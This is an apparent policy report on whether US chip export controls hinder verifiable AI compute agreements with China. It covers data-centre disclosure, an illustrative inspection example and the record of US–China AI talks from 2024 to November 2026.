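China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 2022. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, when Chinese organisations announced a new supercomputer, the United States often responded by putting those involved on the Entity List. Pilz and colleagues, in a study that Epoch AI helped to produce, think this practice, which began before the chip controls, is the likely reason China stopped. They say the chip controls "may have" given owners a further reason for secrecy, particularly if they were using smuggled chips.

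However, Pilz and colleagues did not find that their own data on Chinese systems had become less complete. Their dataset of AI supercomputers, built from public sources, covered 14 percent of China's total computing power in 2020, 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, based on estimates of that total by the market research firm IDC. They estimate a similar coverage of 10 to 20 percent for the United States. The number of Chinese systems they added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but had risen again by 2024.

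This is decent evidence that the controls did not cause a general information blackout, and that most companies everywhere disclose little about their data centres. It is weaker evidence about secret systems, because any that IDC also missed would not affect the coverage figure. The study also found that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips. It identified only about 2,000 of the more than 200,000 A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought. Inspectors would need these details to compare a data centre's contents with sales records.

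Another problem is that Beijing may see tracking as spying, as the Chinese internet regulator's questioning of Nvidia suggested. If the Chip Security Act passes, the suspicion that American chips send information to Washington will be partly correct. Some proposals would also shut down chips whose location could not be verified. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one country to hold that power. The technology might be easier to accept if both governments ran the servers and could examine the design, but Chinese officials will probably have first encountered it as a way to enforce the controls.

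### An illustrative cap of 100,000 chips

A simple example shows how much unrecorded chips matter. All the inputs are assumptions:

- The agreement allows a country 100,000 H100 equivalents, and the country declares exactly that many.
- Where sales records exist, inspectors' counts are accurate to within 2 percent.
- In the first case, the country imported all its chips and records exist for every one.
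- In the second case, a third of the declared chips, about 33,000, are smuggled or domestic. Inspectors have no access to the data centres or factories and rely on outside estimates.
- Those estimates are as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, where the highest plausible figure is about 2.4 times the median.

In the first case, the largest violation that could escape notice is:

100,000 × 2% = 2,000

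In the second case, the recorded chips leave room for about 1,300 extra (67,000 × 2%). The unrecorded ones leave room for far more:

33,000 × 2.4 = 79,200, which is 46,200 more than declared

| | All chips recorded | A third unrecorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Highest plausible number of recorded chips | 102,000 | 68,300 |
| Highest plausible number of unrecorded chips | 0 | 79,200 |
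| Highest plausible total | 102,000 | 147,500 |
| Largest hidden violation | 2,000 | 47,500 |

The possible violation grows from 2 percent of the cap to nearly half of it. Inspectors could not distinguish a country with 47,500 extra chips from one that was keeping its promise. The country could also divide the chips among 48 sites of about 1,000 each, which satellites would probably miss. Training one model across so many sites would be slower, but each site could run finished models on its own.

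Even the 2,000 chips in the first case are about as many as DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model. Good records can prevent a country from secretly building a much larger stock than its rival's, but they can't rule out every training run that might matter.

A cautious negotiator could assume the highest figure for unrecorded chips and let the country keep only about 21,000 recorded ones, instead of 67,000. A country that really had 33,000 unrecorded chips would then have to give up almost half of its compute because of an uncertainty it might be unable to resolve. Giving inspectors access would be a better remedy. If inspections narrowed the error on the unrecorded chips to 20 percent, the largest hidden violation would fall from 47,500 chips to about 8,000.

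The assumption of a third is not extreme. The Institute for Progress expected smuggled chips alone to supply 22 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2026, and Huawei's output for that year would equal nearly another fifth of that compute. The error may be too wide for Huawei's chips, since they come from known factories.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring an arms deal has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is and how to attack it. When no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, rivals keep arming even if both would prefer a deal that saved them money.

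Verification is harder when a technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Inspectors cannot tell from an AI chip itself which kind of use it serves, so they have to examine the work it does. That could expose a company's models and customers as well as military secrets. American companies would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors, who would want to see the clusters that train the world's most advanced models.

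The chip controls make this trade-off harder in two ways. A large unrecorded stock of chips means inspectors need more access before they can reassure anyone, as the example shows. The controls also make access more dangerous for China. If American inspectors found smuggled chips in a data centre, Washington could use their serial numbers to trace and close the supply route. If they visited Huawei's factories, they would learn which machines and materials were in short supply, and BIS could restrict those next. Supercomputer announcements have already led to sanctions, and Chinese organisations have learned from this that what they disclose can be used against them.

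An agreement could bar both governments from using inspection results for export enforcement. Beijing would have reason to doubt that promise, since American officials would still know what the inspections had revealed. A promise to ease the controls while inspections continued would be more convincing, because China would have less to lose from disclosure.

Strictly enforcing the controls and tracking exports now would make a future chip count more accurate, because inspectors would have fewer smuggled chips to find, but it would not make China more willing to allow the count.

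Better technology might reveal less confidential information. A location signal need not identify the building, and limiting the connections between chips requires no access to code. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be impossible to break, as long as inspectors can see when someone has tampered with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same standard to its seals.

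But the tools that would best protect secrets are among the least ready. Ansari says that on-chip meters that count calculations and cryptographic proofs of what a chip has trained still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make chips harder to count. An agreement reached sooner would have to rely mainly on inspectors visiting data centres, the method that is ready now but exposes the most secrets.

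## US–China talks on AI while the controls were in force

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, 19 months after the first chip rule. By November 2026 they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. This record is the best available test of Sebastian Mallaby's worry that the controls deprived Washington of a partner. No published account of these meetings mentions a limit on compute.

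### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at their California summit in November 2023, a month after BIS had extended the controls to Nvidia's modified chips. Before the delegations met, an American official ruled out bargaining over chips, telling reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and that the talks would not promote joint research, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

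Chinese officials objected to the controls at the first meeting of the US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) says that China "made clear its solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) does not mention this objection, but says that the United States raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Both accounts describe an exchange of views on AI risks and how to manage them. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that this was expected.

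In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. They say that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The mismatch was probably smaller than they suggest, because the White House's list of the Chinese delegation also includes the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. But if the discussion did drift into trade, the controls probably took up time that the delegates could have spent on AI risks.

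Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that the two governments had planned a second round of talks, which did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to office. The change of president could explain this as easily as the new chip controls of December 2024.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden met Xi in Lima for the last time as president. The two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout also records that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations.

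Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons a year after they had agreed to discuss AI. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to do so and called human control "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Even so, China had resisted making a public declaration until then, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports. The United States made no new concession, because a White House memorandum had already set the same rule for American forces in October.

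Sullivan started with human control of nuclear weapons, which was about the easiest question available. Governments own all of these weapons, and a president can personally promise that a human will decide whether to use them. Limiting compute would be harder because companies own most AI chips and use them mainly for civilian work. A limit would therefore do both economies some harm, and inspectors would have to look inside private data centres to check it.

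MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima statement was not a bargain, because each side would have kept humans in control whatever the other did, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, the statement resembles President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, except that two governments announced it together. It serves a shared interest but lacks the reciprocity that the 1961 definitions of arms control require.

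Xi attacked the chip controls at the same meeting, saying in his opening remarks that "'Small yard, high fences' is not what a major country should pursue" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). Sullivan said that Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep the controls (WUTC, 2024). BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory 16 days after the meeting. China retaliated with its ban on metal exports, but the Lima statement survived the dispute. In May 2026 the Fudan scholars still described it as an important consensus between the two countries.

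### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation, but no dialogue followed that year. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so they could repair their systems, but it included no Chinese institutions and turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

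Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Before the visit, the Wall Street Journal reported three likely topics: powerful models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. The presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke more broadly of developing and governing AI for the common welfare.

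American statements conflicted on whether the presidents had discussed chip controls. Fudan University's post-summit analysis quotes one statement that the issue "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". On 31 May, BIS confirmed that sellers still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Plans for the dialogue continued, and in July Reuters reported that it would take place in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

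### New York and Washington, September 2026

By then the two countries' trade negotiators were handling AI as well. Washington kept the AI talks separate from export controls, although the Fudan scholars had expected the talks to move towards them because the same people dealt with both subjects. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), these controls are the subject that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. In its readout, China described the exchanges as candid and constructive but did not address Bessent's proposal.

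Beijing accepted a version of it within the week. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts, which are almost identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

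Greer again said that the most advanced chips were outside the negotiations. He called them "the crown jewels of American technology" in The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful because governments may be unable to tell whether an AI system has malfunctioned or someone has used it to attack them. Suppose software agents running on Chinese servers broke into an American power company's network. Washington might suspect the Chinese military when the cause was a criminal gang or a company that had lost control of its model. A quick and credible message from Beijing could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and it did not limit weapons either.

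Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that when the presidents announced the channel, the White House did not say what would count as an incident. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue due that month would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue had not yet taken place a week later.

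Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. An international agency that counted chips or capped compute would be hard to reconcile with that position.

### Shenzhen and the November rule

BIS filed its rule on rented computing on Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. China's ministries protested on Tuesday, and the rule took effect on Thursday, the day the presidents met.

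On Friday Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He presented this agreement as one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

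The understanding goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second, since a human would still have ordered the operation. AsiaOne quotes no Chinese official on the subject, but Bessent's claim is plausible. China's 2025 white paper on arms control also called for human control of weapons, and the Pentagon adopted a policy in 2012 that requires human judgment over the use of force. As in Lima, each side may have promised only what it already intended to do.

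The Shenzhen understanding is in one respect closer to arms control than the chip controls are, because it concerns how both militaries use AI and would restrain American forces too. Hedley Bull's definition of arms control covers the use of weapons as well as their number. But nobody has proposed a way to verify compliance, and software that recommends a target looks much the same from outside as software that chooses one.

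Bessent said that Washington had made no concessions on chips. He said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. It is unclear from the report whether Trump took this line with Xi in person. Bessent added that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 because China was trying to develop its own chips.

Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia probably influenced the rule's timing more than the summit did. Still, the US government could have waited, as it reportedly did during the tariff talks of summer 2025. It went ahead with the rule, and Beijing did not cancel the meeting.

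Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of 2026. They still have to decide what happens to the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January.

### Whether the controls blocked cooperation

The table sets each meeting beside the nearest change to the controls.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Were chip controls raised? | Nearest change to the controls |
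| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Yes, by China | Wider chip rule in force since November 2023 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Yes, by Xi | Memory restricted 16 days later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | American statements conflict | Licences for Chinese companies abroad confirmed 16 days later |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | American proposal for incident alerts | Excluded, according to Greer | No major change that month |
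| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Not part of the negotiations, according to Greer | No major change that month |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Unclear | Rule on rented computing took effect the same day |

The controls have not prevented all cooperation. The two governments reached their broadest understanding so far in the same week as a major new restriction. If the controls prevented cooperation, the talks should have gone best when Washington was relaxing the rules, but the two governments held no AI dialogue in 2025, when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and reopened sales of the H20.

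Beijing breaks off talks when it considers a grievance serious enough. In July 2024 it suspended consultations on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not suspended the AI talks in protest at the chip controls. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship, and pointed to China's protest in Geneva. The two governments have kept AI more separate than that warning suggested, though mostly because Washington refused to negotiate over chips and Beijing was willing to keep talking anyway.

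It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that the controls might allow agreements that require little of either government but rule out more demanding ones. Nothing the two governments have agreed so far requires either to give up chips, delay a model or admit inspectors. China might deeply resent the controls and still want a phone line for emergencies.

But the lack of a deal on compute doesn't show that the controls prevented one. Kratsios's position would be an obstacle even if China could buy any chip, and so would Beijing's long refusal to accept limits that leave it in second place. The two governments had held no official talks on AI before October 2022, so there is also no earlier period to compare with. For the same reason, no one can show from the record that the controls gave Washington leverage that brought China into talks. Mythos is at least as good an explanation for the revival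 of talks in 2026, since it gave both governments a specific danger to worry about.

Chris McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls kept out of the dialogue, but they disagree about what it should achieve. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, would like a safety agreement that held back Chinese AI somewhat and American AI a little. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, think this is too ambitious. They want experts to share methods for testing models and reducing risks, and they warn Washington against using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

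Keeping the AI talks separate from the chip controls has probably protected them from a dispute in which neither side will give way. It also leaves the governments no forum to discuss exchanging chips for a limit on compute. In September 2026 Greer excluded the most advanced chips from the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue the two governments announced that week covers risks, benefits and incidents.
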